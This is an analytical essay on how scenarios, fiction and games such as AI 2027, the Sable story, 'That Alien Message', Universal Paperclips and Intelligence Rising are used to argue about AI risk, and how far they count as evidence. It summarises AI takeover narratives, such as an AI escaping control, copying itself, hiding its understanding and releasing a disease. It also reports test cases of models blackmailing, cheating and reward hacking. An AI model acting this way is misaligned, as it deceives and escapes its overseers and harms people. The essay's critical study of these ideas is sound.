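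AI 2027 was written one period at a time until it reached an ending, then thrown away and started again. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the result. AI 2027 reports that the race ending came first and that no particular ending was planned. The slowdown ending was added afterwards to show a more hopeful outcome as well, so it is harder to treat as a forecast. Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more engaging. According to his co-authors, "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". Readers can't always tell which parts are his, and Bostrom's good-story bias would lead them to give the fun parts too much weight.

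Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares make a different claim for the story that takes up one of the three parts of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). A company called Galvanic sets an AI named Sable to work on famous mathematical problems, using an enormous number of chips. Sable works out that it could better achieve its goals by escaping the company's control. It copies itself to other computers, earns money and finds people to work for it. Later it releases a disease that causes cancer, and people give AI systems more computing power in the hope of a cure. Once Sable has machines that can do its human helpers' work, it no longer needs people, and everyone dies.

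Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect events to follow the plot of their Sable story. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the route, just as someone playing the best chess program can expect to lose without knowing which moves it will make. The story is therefore mainly an illustration. It also gives readers who can't see how software could kill anybody one example of how it might.

For the story to prove that a path to extinction exists, each of its steps must be possible. Biologists would have to judge whether the disease is possible, and computer-security experts whether the escape is. If they found an impossible step, they would rule out this path but not others.

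### Why write a story at all?

Kokotajlo and his co-authors concede that they have set themselves "an impossible task", and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go. They still think it worth attempting, just as American military planners think it worth working through a war over Taiwan. They say that telling the whole story made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and sometimes changed how likely they thought something was. A writer can claim that "AI could escape human control" without deciding who would notice first, whether the government would know, or how far behind the competitors would be, but has to decide these things to write a chapter about what happens in October.

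They also argue that concrete predictions let people check years later who was right. Kokotajlo had already made such predictions in "What 2026 Looks Like", a scenario he wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He predicted that AI models would reason step by step in text, that the United States would restrict exports of AI chips, and that single training runs would cost $100 million. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that a reader who didn't know the scenario's date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history of the last four years".

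That is a good record, although the co-authors acknowledge that the 2021 scenario also got many things wrong. People remember the scenario partly because of that record, and someone who followed AI research closely in 2021 might have found some of the predictions unsurprising. Still, several specific predictions came true, which luck does not explain well.

Each added detail makes the whole story less probable, which people easily overlook because of the conjunction fallacy. Kokotajlo and his co-authors can accept this because they want people to check the details. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that the details of their story will come true, so readers can't test their theory by waiting to see whether those details do.

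### Parables and evidence

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that Yudkowsky and Soares tell stories where they should give evidence. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all valuable work. They point to the chapter meant to explain why AI would have goals unlike ours. It has a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI called Mink, but by their account it contains effectively no empirical research.

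Barnett and his co-authors also say that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory can explain anything. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a chatbot's friendliness is weak evidence of its real motives, because its makers trained it to sound friendly. Their critics reply that a colleague who brings homemade cookies to the office could likewise be generous or planning to poison everyone, but that nobody should believe in a plot without specific evidence of one.

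The cookie example is also invented, and it convinces us because we know from experience that very few colleagues are poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience of machines more capable than people. The two sides have a similar exchange about dragons. Yudkowsky and Soares write that if you tried to enslave young dragons, it would hardly matter how slowly they grew up, because they would still roast you as adults. Barnett and his co-authors object that dragons don't exist, so we can't know whether slower growth would make them safer. They then argue that people would have time to notice and correct problems, using another imaginary group, humans whom engineers have made more intelligent over many generations.

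Their better evidence for that claim is the history of language models. From GPT-1 to GPT-5, they say, OpenAI's models became much more controllable because the company released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. This happened, and any theory that alignment is hopeless under current methods has to account for it. But it doesn't address the worry behind the dragons, that a system might behave well only for as long as it has to.

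In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI models blackmailing people in tests, cheating on coding tasks and encouraging users' delusions. They also include Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, calling itself "MechaHitler". They say this behaviour looks like what they would expect if AI systems had "alien drives". Barnett and his co-authors think it looks human, since Hitler was a person. Neither side had said beforehand what would count as alien behaviour, so each could cite the same list as evidence for its view.

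When a reader reposted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, several people defended the book's reasoning. One argued that some failures may not appear until AI is very capable, so the case for expecting them has to rest partly on logic. The commenter also complained that when researchers do produce such failures in current systems, critics dismiss the test as artificial, although it was only meant to show that the failures are possible. That complaint is fair, but a logical argument still needs true premises. Barnett and his co-authors had also asked for less than their critics implied. They wanted a theory that makes some testable prediction about the systems that come before an unfriendly superintelligence, and did not demand to see the superintelligence itself.

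Another commenter thought the argument about alien motives was unnecessary, because a human who became superintelligent would be dangerous too. Dropping that argument makes the case for AI risk easier to defend, but someone else pointed out that Yudkowsky and Soares made a different case. According to one participant, the philosopher William MacAskill and the editor Clara Collier, who both take AI risk seriously, thought the book's argument had changed too little in response to a decade of progress in AI.

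Many of the other comments were about money. Some readers distrusted the essay because its authors stand to profit from faster AI, and others replied that Yudkowsky's institute pays him $600,000 a year to warn about it. Barnett answered that he had publicly argued for his position since at least 2023, before he had a company to promote.

### How accurate was *AI 2027*?

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*. They were grading their own work, but they released a spreadsheet of the predictions and results. For each measurable prediction, they estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. They then grouped the predictions by subject and averaged the groups. Depending on the kind of average, reality had moved at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace, which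 they summarised as roughly 65%.

If they had averaged the 15 predictions individually, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. This would have given their scenario a higher score, but they reasonably rejected the method because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which they considered less informative than what the systems could do.

| Prediction | In the story | In reality |
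|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | by June 2025 | by October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals in late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Progress fell short of the prediction most clearly on the software test. The best score was 72% at the time of the prediction, and it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13.

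Another grade depended on which forecast they used. METR measures the length of coding tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete 80% of the time. That length had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a typical trajectory from the model behind *AI 2027*. But the graph they originally published contained an error that made the predicted growth look faster, and actual growth was only 0.66 times the pace shown there.

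They also predicted poorly how much AI would speed up AI research, mostly because they had overestimated the starting point. In late 2025, they thought the speed-up was about what they had believed it was at the start of the year. The AI Futures Project told a reader that this had "arguably" made the grade unfairly harsh, since there had been real progress during the year.

Lifland and Kokotajlo judged that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. Companies released AI agents as personal assistants, but few people used them. Coding agents caught on much faster. OpenAI and Anthropic both raised their rating of how much their models could help someone make biological weapons. Some predictions were easy, as Lifland and Kokotajlo admit of a long passage about how companies train models to follow a written specification, which was already true when the scenario came out. They also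 expected no more spontaneous outbursts as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. Grok's "MechaHitler" episode may have proved them wrong, although users had partly prompted it.

*AI 2027* came out in April 2025 and depicts AI going from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. They thought it would probably take somewhat longer still, because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down.

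*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) raised the estimate to roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed, and Kokotajlo used 75% in his own forecast. The new estimate left out some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the increase doesn't mean that AI progress had sped up by the same amount.

They thought the scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate, but the section on the middle of the year, "China Wakes Up", had not. In that section, the Chinese government brings the country's AI projects together and prioritizes computing power, and they had seen no sign of this. Their largest numerical error was about how prominent AI would become in public opinion. The survey they had chosen showed no increase, but they suspected it was a poor measure.

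Grading a story about the future by speed is generous, because it assumes that the world is following the same route. If AI progress were going to stop short of superintelligence, it might still look like a slower version of *AI 2027* for years. Kokotajlo's method includes a step for asking whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but he and his colleagues decide when that has happened. An outsider could reasonably count the absence so far of the scenario's Chinese project as a departure from the story rather than a delay, since the rivalry with China is a large part of the pressure on OpenBrain's committee.

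### Ahead of the story or behind it?

The marks changed again in November 2026, after METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

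Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that, if METR was right, AI was now speeding up AI progress by an amount it doesn't reach in *AI 2027* until five months later. This is compatible with the earlier 75%, which covered the whole list of predictions, because it compares only the acceleration caused by AI. The result surprised them because, less than three months earlier, an effect that large had less than a 4% chance of appearing by November under even the most aggressive version of their model. Lifland's median date for an AI that could replace a company's human researchers moved from about 2030 to 2027.

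Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from other data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he looks at how people inside OpenAI and Google use AI for real research. He says that between June and October, the length of task OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* predicted. Both conclusions could be right, because a company's models can improve quickly on benchmarks while still handling long, messy tasks badly, and because Naam had little data from Anthropic.

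Kokotajlo and his co-authors wanted a story whose predictions anyone could check, and their predictions about products, prices and test scores meet that goal. Their most important prediction, about how much AI speeds up research inside a company, is hard for outsiders to check because they rely largely on what the company lets them see. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

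Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, agreed that forecasts should move earlier. But in *Quickly, There's No Time* he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also worried that people were beginning to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline instead of a possibility. A scenario with 2027 in its title probably makes that mistake easier.

*AI 2027* also looks better when compared with other forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against 18 months of progress and found that the public, AI experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had all expected AI to move too slowly, while the leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd includes himself among those who were too cautious. Although the story in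 *AI 2027* ran somewhat too fast, it may have prepared its readers better than a careful forecast that was much too slow.

Hardly any of this grading tests the scenario's endings. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that predictions about revenue and benchmarks could be graded strictly, while the claims about alignment remained "essentially unfalsifiable at the prediction stage". Someone who expects AI to advance just as fast but remain obedient would have predicted the same revenue and scores. Getting those right is evidence that very capable AI is coming soon, but gives little reason to think that it will turn on people.

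### What would a test of Sable look like?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't give a timetable for Sable, so nobody can calculate its pace. But some steps of the plot could be tested on systems too weak to kill anyone. Researchers could give an AI a lot of computing time to work on a mathematical problem and see whether it starts pursuing something else. They could also check whether it tries to influence its own training, coordinates secretly with copies of itself, or tries to move to unmonitored computers.

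Before each test, Yudkowsky and Soares would have to say how often they expect the behaviour from a system of a given ability, and so would Barnett and his co-authors. Otherwise both sides can explain the result afterwards, as they did with MechaHitler. The two predictions also have to differ. One of the essay's commenters made this point about claims that Yudkowsky foresaw how today's systems would misbehave. In a 1998 experiment, researchers rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a target but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles. People who worked on such systems already knew that the systems exploit badly designed rewards, so Yudkowsky gets little credit for expecting more of this behaviour.

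The Hugging Face attack would have been a useful test if both sides had made their predictions beforehand. It sounds like the middle of the Sable story, although Sable's campaign begins with escape, which the agents never discussed. But the attack was meant to reveal how a test was scored, so it also fits reward hacking, in which a system games the measure of its success. Barnett and his co-authors had already listed reward hacking among the plausible risks of AI.

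Yudkowsky and Soares think that an alignment method can work on every weak system and still fail on the first one strong enough to win, so a long run of good results would reassure them much less than it would Barnett. They may be right, since a weak system has more reason to behave. But if no result from weaker systems could change their minds, it is fair to call their theory unfalsifiable, and people who don't already accept it have little reason to defer to it.

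### "That Alien Message"

In 2008, Yudkowsky wrote a different kind of story, "That Alien Message", which puts the reader in the position of the AI. It is set on an Earth where people are much more intelligent than we are, and one person in a thousand is an Einstein instead of one in a million. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one at a time, in a regular rhythm. People realise that the changes encode pictures.

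In a later video version, the first picture takes about six weeks to arrive and the next comes ten years afterwards. By the fourth picture, people have worked out most of the physics of another, five-dimensional universe. After a thousand years they understand that slow-witted creatures with tentacles are trying to teach them the word "rock". Their own universe is a simulation on the creatures' computer, and the creatures could switch it off.

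People hide how much they understand. When the creatures connect them to an internet, people study it for lifetimes between messages, then trick someone into making proteins that assemble into tiny machines. By then people have been working for a million years, but about three hours have passed for the creatures. Three days later, the proteins are ready and the creatures have lost.

Yudkowsky was arguing against the idea that an AI would be safe if people gave it little information and a narrow way of communicating. A sufficiently intelligent mind might learn far more from a few pictures than we would, and a sufficiently fast one could do years of planning while its keepers finished a sentence. In the original, he claimed that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame.

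The captives in the story live through a million years in three hours, which makes them about three billion times faster than their keepers. They also have a whole planet of researchers and a universe in which to run experiments. One critic enjoyed the story but called it a really bad analogy because of these advantages. A real AI has only the computing power that people give it, and humanity as a whole will usually have more until the AI has taken over part of the world. The AI would need that partial takeover before it could get the thousands of years of thinking time that the captives have from the start.

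The critic also doubted that anyone could work out how a five-dimensional animal reproduces from a video of it touching a rock. The story's defence is that four pictures contain about sixteen million bits, in principle enough to rule out a vast number of possibilities. But many of those bits are redundant, and no one, however intelligent, can distinguish between two explanations that predict exactly the same pictures.

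Another objection is that the creatures have never contacted people before, whereas real developers will have dealt with many weaker systems first, and some of those will probably have misbehaved and made people more cautious. The critic suggested that a realistic first message would be a warning, instead of "rock", that the last people the creatures contacted had caused deaths and that the creatures were now watching every move.

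A defender replied that every analogy fails somewhere, and that people shouldn't look for the story most like the present and expect it to happen again. The defender thought readers should use a story to improve their general understanding and then leave it behind. Another reader agreed that the analogy was poor but thought it conveyed reasonably well why a vastly superhuman AI would be dangerous if it were misaligned. The story supports that conditional claim fairly well. If the captives are that much faster and more intelligent, want to get out and never betray one another in a million years, a slow connection won't stop them. But whether any AI will have such advantages depends on facts about computers, and the story isn't evidence of those, because Yudkowsky chose the numbers that give his captives their advantages.

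The comparison has also become less apt since 2008. Yudkowsky's humans had to infer their keepers' psychology from a few flickering stars. Developers now train language models on a large part of what people have written and connect many of them to the internet, so a real system would not need to be nearly as clever to learn how we think.

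## What can a video game show about AI?

In *Universal Paperclips*, a free browser game based on the paperclip maximiser, players have to act as the AI themselves, whereas Yudkowsky's "That Alien Message" tells readers what people would do in the AI's position. Frank Lantz released the game in 2017, when he directed New York University's Game Center.

At the start, the screen shows little more than a button that makes one paperclip. The player sells the clips, buys wire and clip-making machines, and adjusts the price. As production grows, people trust the AI more, and the player can use this trust to add processors and memory. Curing cancer and bringing about world peace also earn trust, so the player does both in order to make more paperclips. Eventually the player can release a fleet of hypnotic drones. After that, the player no longer has to sell to customers, and turns the Earth, and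 then the rest of the universe, into paperclips.

A player can do all this without disliking anyone. The screen shows wire, clips and computing power but no people, and players can easily forget about people while the totals are rising. Players also work out for themselves that computing power, money and trust help with almost every problem, which is instrumental convergence seen from the machine's side. But they discover only what succeeds under Lantz's rules, and he decided that the drones would work and that nobody would manage to switch the machine off.

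The game designer and critic Ian Bogost uses the term "procedural rhetoric" for persuading people through rules. To argue that greed leads to ruin, a novelist can write about a greedy man who loses everything, while a game designer can write rules under which greedy players go bankrupt and let players find that out. The rules contain the designer's theory of what causes what, and players have to learn that theory to do well.

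Players can learn a game's rules without believing that they describe the real world. Someone can play chess well, for example, without concluding that real bishops travel diagonally. Psychology of Games' *Podcast 66 procedural rhetoric in games* (2021) asks whether players even notice a message that exists only in the rules and is never explained. Experiments such as Appel and Richter's don't settle this, because they tested readers rather than players. Acting on a claim could make it more convincing than reading it, or players could treat the rules as obstacles and never think about what they represent.

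Rachovitsky Duarte's *Serious games conscientious design values at play in Kabul Kaboom Hush* quotes the designer Chris Crawford, who wrote that a game can be "at most a subset of reality". Someone has to choose that subset, and the choice can produce the lesson players learn. PBS's *Can Games Change How We Think About Science?* describes a traffic game in which each player presses a key to control the speed of one car on a circular road. The cars soon collide, and players are supposed to learn that human drivers cause jams and accidents that self-driving cars would avoid. That may be true, but players with one key and no view of the road are not much like drivers, so the controls cause some of the crashes.

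### Superintelligence in *Civilization*

In January 2018, the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) released a modification of *Civilization V*, a strategy game in which players lead a people from ancient times into the near future. According to CSER's *Civilization V video game mod superintelligent AI*, Shai Shapira developed the mod and the researcher Shahar Avin managed the project. Avin called games "an excellent way to deliver a complex message to a wide audience".

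Rock Paper Shotgun's review *How the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's Civ V mod* explains the rules. Players normally achieve a scientific victory by launching a spaceship, but in the mod they have to accumulate AI research. Every research centre, whoever owns it, adds to a shared risk counter. If the counter reaches 800, a rogue superintelligence takes over and everybody loses. Safety centres slow the counter, but players can research AI long before they can build safety centres. Militarised AI strengthens an army and also raises the risk.

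The reviewer thought the game was accurate in showing that safety comes late and that whoever finishes first wins everything. But the reviewer judged accuracy by what AI safety advocates say, and the designers were presumably working from the same arguments, so their agreement is little evidence about the real world.

The reviewer, playing on a fairly easy setting, was far enough ahead of the other civilisations to wait for the safety centres without any pressure to race. One of the main lessons the designers intended, that rivalry tempts people to take risks, therefore depended on the difficulty level. The reviewer also objected to the visible counter, because in reality much of the danger comes from not knowing where the limit is. Still, a long game that ended without warning wouldn't be much fun. The reasons for taking the threat seriously were in the game's built-in encyclopaedia, which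 the reviewer found only after finishing.

Mike Cook, a games researcher who built a program that designs games, made a stronger criticism. In a passage quoted in *We have to be twice as careful when talking about difficult topics* (2018), a discussion on the website MetaFilter, he pointed out that the rogue AI always arrives unless players prevent it by building safety labs, which he assumed the designers had modelled on CSER. He wouldn't have minded much if a hobbyist had made the game. But with Cambridge's name attached, the game carried "the weight of academic endorsement", and players might take its rules more seriously than they deserved. Rock Paper Shotgun adds that CSER stood to gain from exaggerating the threat, at least until people stopped trusting it.

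Some of the press coverage supports Cook's point about the name. Game Developer's headline was *Civilization V mod adds realistic superintelligent AI research*, and PC Gamer's was *University of Cambridge launches Civ 5 superintelligence mod*. But the number 800 was a choice with no realistic basis, and a hobbyist could have made the same choice without anyone calling it research.

Cook's criticism doesn't show that the underlying worry is wrong, and the project had a purpose besides publicity. Avin told MIT Technology Review, in *A game of Civilization may help people understand AI's existential threat*, that the team wanted to test its own understanding of the concepts and see how players respond. Writing rules is a good way to find gaps in a theory because a game designer has to specify details that a researcher can leave vague, such as how much safety work reduces risk, and may notice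 that nobody knows the answer.

The designers could have answered part of Cook's objection by choosing the limit at random, hiding it from players, and leaving it out of some games entirely. Players would then have had to decide how careful to be without knowing whether the danger was real. This would have modeled the disagreement about AI better, though it would probably have made the game more annoying to play.

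The modification also inherited *Civilization*'s theory of history. Every civilization discovers technologies in an order the designers fixed, and, as one MetaFilter commenter complained, none can lose a technology however many people die. *Cultural Success in Civ V* notes that two of the ways to win require building the United Nations headquarters or the Apollo Program, even for a player leading Carthage. When CSER added AI to this system, superintelligence became another stage that any sufficiently advanced civilization can reach. Some players will have been too used to this substantial assumption to notice it.

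### Ending the world by fiat

A developer making a game about ethics and alignment once asked LessWrong users for advice. One suggested making it almost unwinnable, to convey how hard alignment is. Players who lose twenty times may well believe that alignment is hard, but they lost because the developer made the game hard. The developer could have changed a few numbers and convinced them that alignment is easy.

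Another commenter, who teaches game theory, proposed a short game in which the player and three computer opponents run AI companies. Each company decides how much risk of ending the world to take. Companies that take more risk than their rivals score more if the world survives, and at the end their combined risk determines whether it does. Somebody objected that this begged the question, because if the aim was to teach players why optimism is dangerous, the game couldn't just announce that unaligned AI ends the world. The game theorist agreed that the proposal didn't establish why AI was dangerous, but thought it helped explain why companies find it hard to coordinate.

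Both were right, as a version with invented numbers shows. Suppose the four companies compete for 100 points. Each can be careful or reckless, and each reckless company adds ten percentage points to the chance that the world ends. If the world survives, the reckless companies share the points equally, or all four do if none was reckless. If the world ends, everyone scores nothing.

| Other companies that are reckless | Average score if careful | Average score if reckless |
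|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 90 |
| 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 2 | 0 | 23.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 15 |

A company scores more by being reckless, whatever the others do. If all four are reckless, each averages 15 points instead of the 25 it could have had, and there is a 40% chance that the world ends. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and everyone ends up worse off. Players might not have expected this result, but it follows from the rules.

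The danger is one of the game's rules, not a result of playing it. The dilemma also depends on scoring the end of the world as zero, the same as losing to a competitor. If a company lost more than 650 points when the world ended, being careful would be its best choice whatever the others did. People who disagree about whether AI companies are in such a dilemma could usefully argue about the size of that loss, since company leaders would presumably rather lose to a rival than die. The leaders might still be reckless if they thought the chance of disaster was much lower than 10%.

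Some designers care more about the conclusion than about how players reach it. *AI safety the hypothetical video game*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a game that would "increase society's estimate of p(doom)", meaning the probability of catastrophe. In *A browser game about AI safety*, a developer called Nick describes a game he made for a contest run by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI. The player runs a small AI lab that soon has a rival. Nick hopes people will share the game with friends who don't know what alignment is, because "sometimes a game gets through where an essay wouldn't". He may be right, but if a game gets through because players can't argue back, that is no reason to trust what they learn.

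### The quarians and the geth

*Mass Effect* has a much more elaborate story. BioWare released the trilogy between 2007 and 2012, and many people spent over a hundred hours playing it. The player is Commander Shepard, a human soldier whose decisions carry over from one game to the next.

About three centuries before the story begins, a species called the quarians built the geth, a race of networked machines, as labourers. As the geth became more intelligent, they began asking questions about themselves. The quarians feared a rebellion and tried to destroy them, but the geth fought back and won. The surviving quarians fled into space, where their descendants live on a fleet of ships. The geth stayed behind and left others alone for hundreds of years.

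In the first game, the geth are mostly enemies for Shepard to shoot, and players hear about the war from a quarian. In the second, Shepard meets Legion, a geth who tells the geth's side. The geth Shepard fought in the first game belong to a breakaway faction that Legion calls heretics. They are allied with the Reapers, gigantic machines that return every 50,000 years to exterminate all spacefaring life.

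Legion wants help because the heretics are developing a virus that would make the other geth agree with them. Shepard can blow up the heretics' base or use the virus to make them agree with Legion. The games critic Shamus Young (2015), in *Mass Effect Retrospective 21*, calls this choice the most interesting question in the series. Some players ask which option is better for the galaxy, and others ask whether they would rather die or have someone rewrite their beliefs without their knowledge.

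Rewriting the heretic geth is a good thought experiment because the writers state the assumptions clearly (the virus will work, and there isn't time to persuade anyone), and the question is a moral one, so it doesn't matter that geth don't exist. Alignment research raises a similar question. Someone who thinks it would be monstrous to rewrite the heretics should be able to say why training an AI system to want different things is acceptable. They might answer that current systems have no beliefs or wishes of the kind that matter, or that shaping a mind as it develops differs from overwriting a finished one.

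In the third game, the quarians attack the geth to recover their planet, and the geth accept help from the Reapers to survive. Shepard may be able to make peace, depending on earlier decisions. Otherwise one side destroys the other.

Another important machine in the story is EDI, an AI that runs Shepard's ship. Cerberus, an extremist organisation, built her partly from Reaper technology and restricted what she could do. After the pilot removes the restrictions, she repeatedly risks her life for the crew and begins an awkward romance with him.

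### The law at the end of *Mass Effect*

At the end of the trilogy, Shepard meets the intelligence that controls the Reapers, which appears as a ghostly boy. It explains that advanced species always build machines that destroy them. The Reapers prevent this by killing the advanced species first. Shepard can then destroy all synthetic life, take control of the Reapers, or merge organic and synthetic life.

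In *Mass Effect Retrospective 49* (2016), Young argues that the trilogy's events contradict this. The quarians were the aggressors in their war, and the geth turned hostile to everyone else only under Reaper influence. EDI is loyal despite having bad parts and bad creators. The only AIs that seem to threaten everyone are "the ones designed to save organics from AI". A player can raise some of these points with the boy, but it makes no difference. Young writes, "You have to accept this broken premise or turn the game off." After complaints about the ending, BioWare released an update that lets Shepard refuse all three choices, but then the Reapers win.

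The boy's claim can be partly defended, because it is about what happens eventually, and the geth's three centuries of restraint are short compared with the many cycles the Reapers have seen. In a later add-on, an ancient species explains that its subjects kept building machines that destroyed them, so it built an intelligence to solve the problem, and the intelligence turned on its makers. But players only hear about these cases and don't see them happen. The Reapers also make their law hard to test, since they kill each civilisation before anyone can see whether its machines would have done so.

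Some forum writers nevertheless use the trilogy as a lesson in alignment. An essay on LessWrong treats the Reapers' controller as a misaligned AI. Its makers asked it to end the conflict between organic and synthetic life, and it decided to do so by exterminating advanced organic life at regular intervals. This illustrates the King Midas problem well. The essay concludes that, without proper alignment, an AI will probably exterminate humanity and we will face the same problem as the humans in *Mass Effect*. That may be true, but the plot is not evidence for it, and treating it as evidence is the fallacy that Yudkowsky described.

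A commenter under Young's post made a similar claim. He thought self-improving AI would almost inevitably doom humanity, if only because some short-sighted group would eventually build a violent one. So he had no objection to the Reapers' law, but he agreed that the writers had supported it badly, and he wanted at least one example of machines wiping out a civilisation. Because his argument doesn't come from the story, people can assess it without having played the game.

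The LessWrong essay treats this story as a reason to restrain AI, but Yussef Cole, in Unwinnable's *The Mass Effect Issue*, finds in its ending a reason to distrust the people who ask for restraint. He compares players who demanded a different ending to technology executives such as Elon Musk, who warn that AI could rebel. He thinks both groups see major change as a threat to their own power, and that the ending teaches players to accept that some outcomes are inescapable. The story can't show which view is right about real machines.

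The writers had also considered a different explanation. Young quotes Drew Karpyshyn, lead writer of the first game, who said that the Reapers might have been killing organic species because those species' use of "dark energy" was hastening the end of the universe. Karpyshyn admitted the idea was vague, and BioWare dropped it. If BioWare had kept it, players could have fought the same enemies for the same hundred hours without being told at the end that machines always turn on their makers.

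Players can easily mistake a stipulation like this for a result. In a novel, the author obviously decides what happens, but playing a game can feel like doing an experiment because players make decisions, see the consequences and can start again to try something else. Finishing *Mass Effect* five times provides no more evidence for the Reapers' law than finishing it once, because the script is the same each time. A useful test is whether the outcome could have surprised the people who made the game. BioWare wrote everything the boy says, so none of it could have surprised them, but CSER may well have been surprised that someone could play its race towards superintelligence without feeling any need to hurry.

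### Games built for inquiry

*Intelligence Rising*, a role-play exercise about a race to build very advanced AI, leaves more room for surprise because people play all the main parts. Avin, who managed the *Civilization* project, helped design it. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) describe the early versions, which they had tried at more than 30 events with 3 to 70 people.

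In one version, eight players represent the governments of China and the United States and the companies Tencent and Alphabet. In each turn they negotiate, then choose actions, some of them secret. They also assign a limited number of researchers to projects on a chart of AI technologies and roll dice to see whether the projects succeed. A facilitator decides the outcome of everything else and announces the new state of the world. At the end, players discuss what surprised them and which of the facilitator's decisions they disagreed with.

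*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what three facilitators learned from 43 later games. Spying was widespread, and the theft of AI models or algorithms was among the most common events. Companies told governments that safety mattered but often neglected it internally. Players usually divided into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI. Government policy was slow and mostly reactive. Good outcomes almost always required cooperation between teams that had strong reasons to compete, and deception was common even when they reached agreements.

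The designers built some of this into the exercise by making it about a race and assuming that AI advances quickly. Avin and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that they made this assumption partly to create a more dramatic game, and they told players about it afterwards. The rules include ways for everyone to lose, and facilitators differed slightly in how they decided whether an advanced AI was safe. The games therefore can't show that AI will advance quickly or be dangerous. But no rule required a company to mislead a government, so when players did this repeatedly, the facilitators learned something about how people behave in that situation.

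It is less clear whose behavior the games show. At least 39 of the 43 games included someone who worked in AI development or governance, or was training to. Five took place at effective altruism conferences. Such players make more informed decisions, but many have also read that AI will lead to an arms race and may act that out. The 2019 paper found that players often had little idea what the head of an AI lab does. Later, even American players struggled to switch between portraying a Democratic and a Republican president.

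People may also behave differently in a game than they would in real life. Avin and colleagues noticed that players nearly always kept pursuing more advanced AI with all the resources they could spare, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had proved dangerous. Real companies may do the same. But people who choose to play a game about advanced AI naturally want to see some, and they face no real danger if it goes wrong.

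Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators helped design the exercise, ran it, decided what happened in the games and then wrote the paper. They had filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from their memory. They say that running the games made them considerably more worried that an AI race could cause a war. Other facilitators running the same exercise might have become less worried.

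Some evidence suggests that role-play can predict human decisions. Avin and colleagues cite research by Kesten Green, Andreas Graefe and J. Scott Armstrong on forecasting what people will do in conflicts. Both experts and novices forecast very badly when they only imagined themselves in the other side's position. When people took on the roles and interacted with one another, their decisions matched the real ones much more often. The researchers had real decisions to compare with, but nobody yet has any for a confrontation over superintelligence. *Intelligence Rising* also depends on a facilitator's guesses about technology, and the research didn't test such guesses.

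Professional wargamers have long worried about the facilitator's power. In a 2013 article, Stephen Downes-Martin called adjudication the "diabolus in machina" (the devil in the machine) of wargaming. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) cites his article and applies wargamers' methods to tests that an AI grades.

A better test of *Intelligence Rising* would use facilitators who hadn't designed it. They could run some games with fast AI progress and others with slow, or make AI harmless in half of them without telling the players. If the teams still divided into blocs and deceived each other, those patterns wouldn't depend on the designers' views about AI. The designers have evaluated how the exercise affects participants, but in 2024 they described that work as forthcoming.

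Other exercises have narrower aims. The AI Futures Project used tabletop games to work out parts of *AI 2027*. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes HAIWIRE, a game for practising a response to an accident involving AI. Players draw a random incident, say what they would do, then draw a series of complications and respond to each. The game needs little validation if the aim is only to find problems such as nobody knowing who is allowed to switch the system off.

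*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* also replaces the human players with a language model, which can finish a game in under a minute, while a small group takes twenty minutes or more. Researchers could then run thousands of games and see how often each outcome occurs. But those frequencies would describe the model's output, and the model learned from human writing, which includes many stories.

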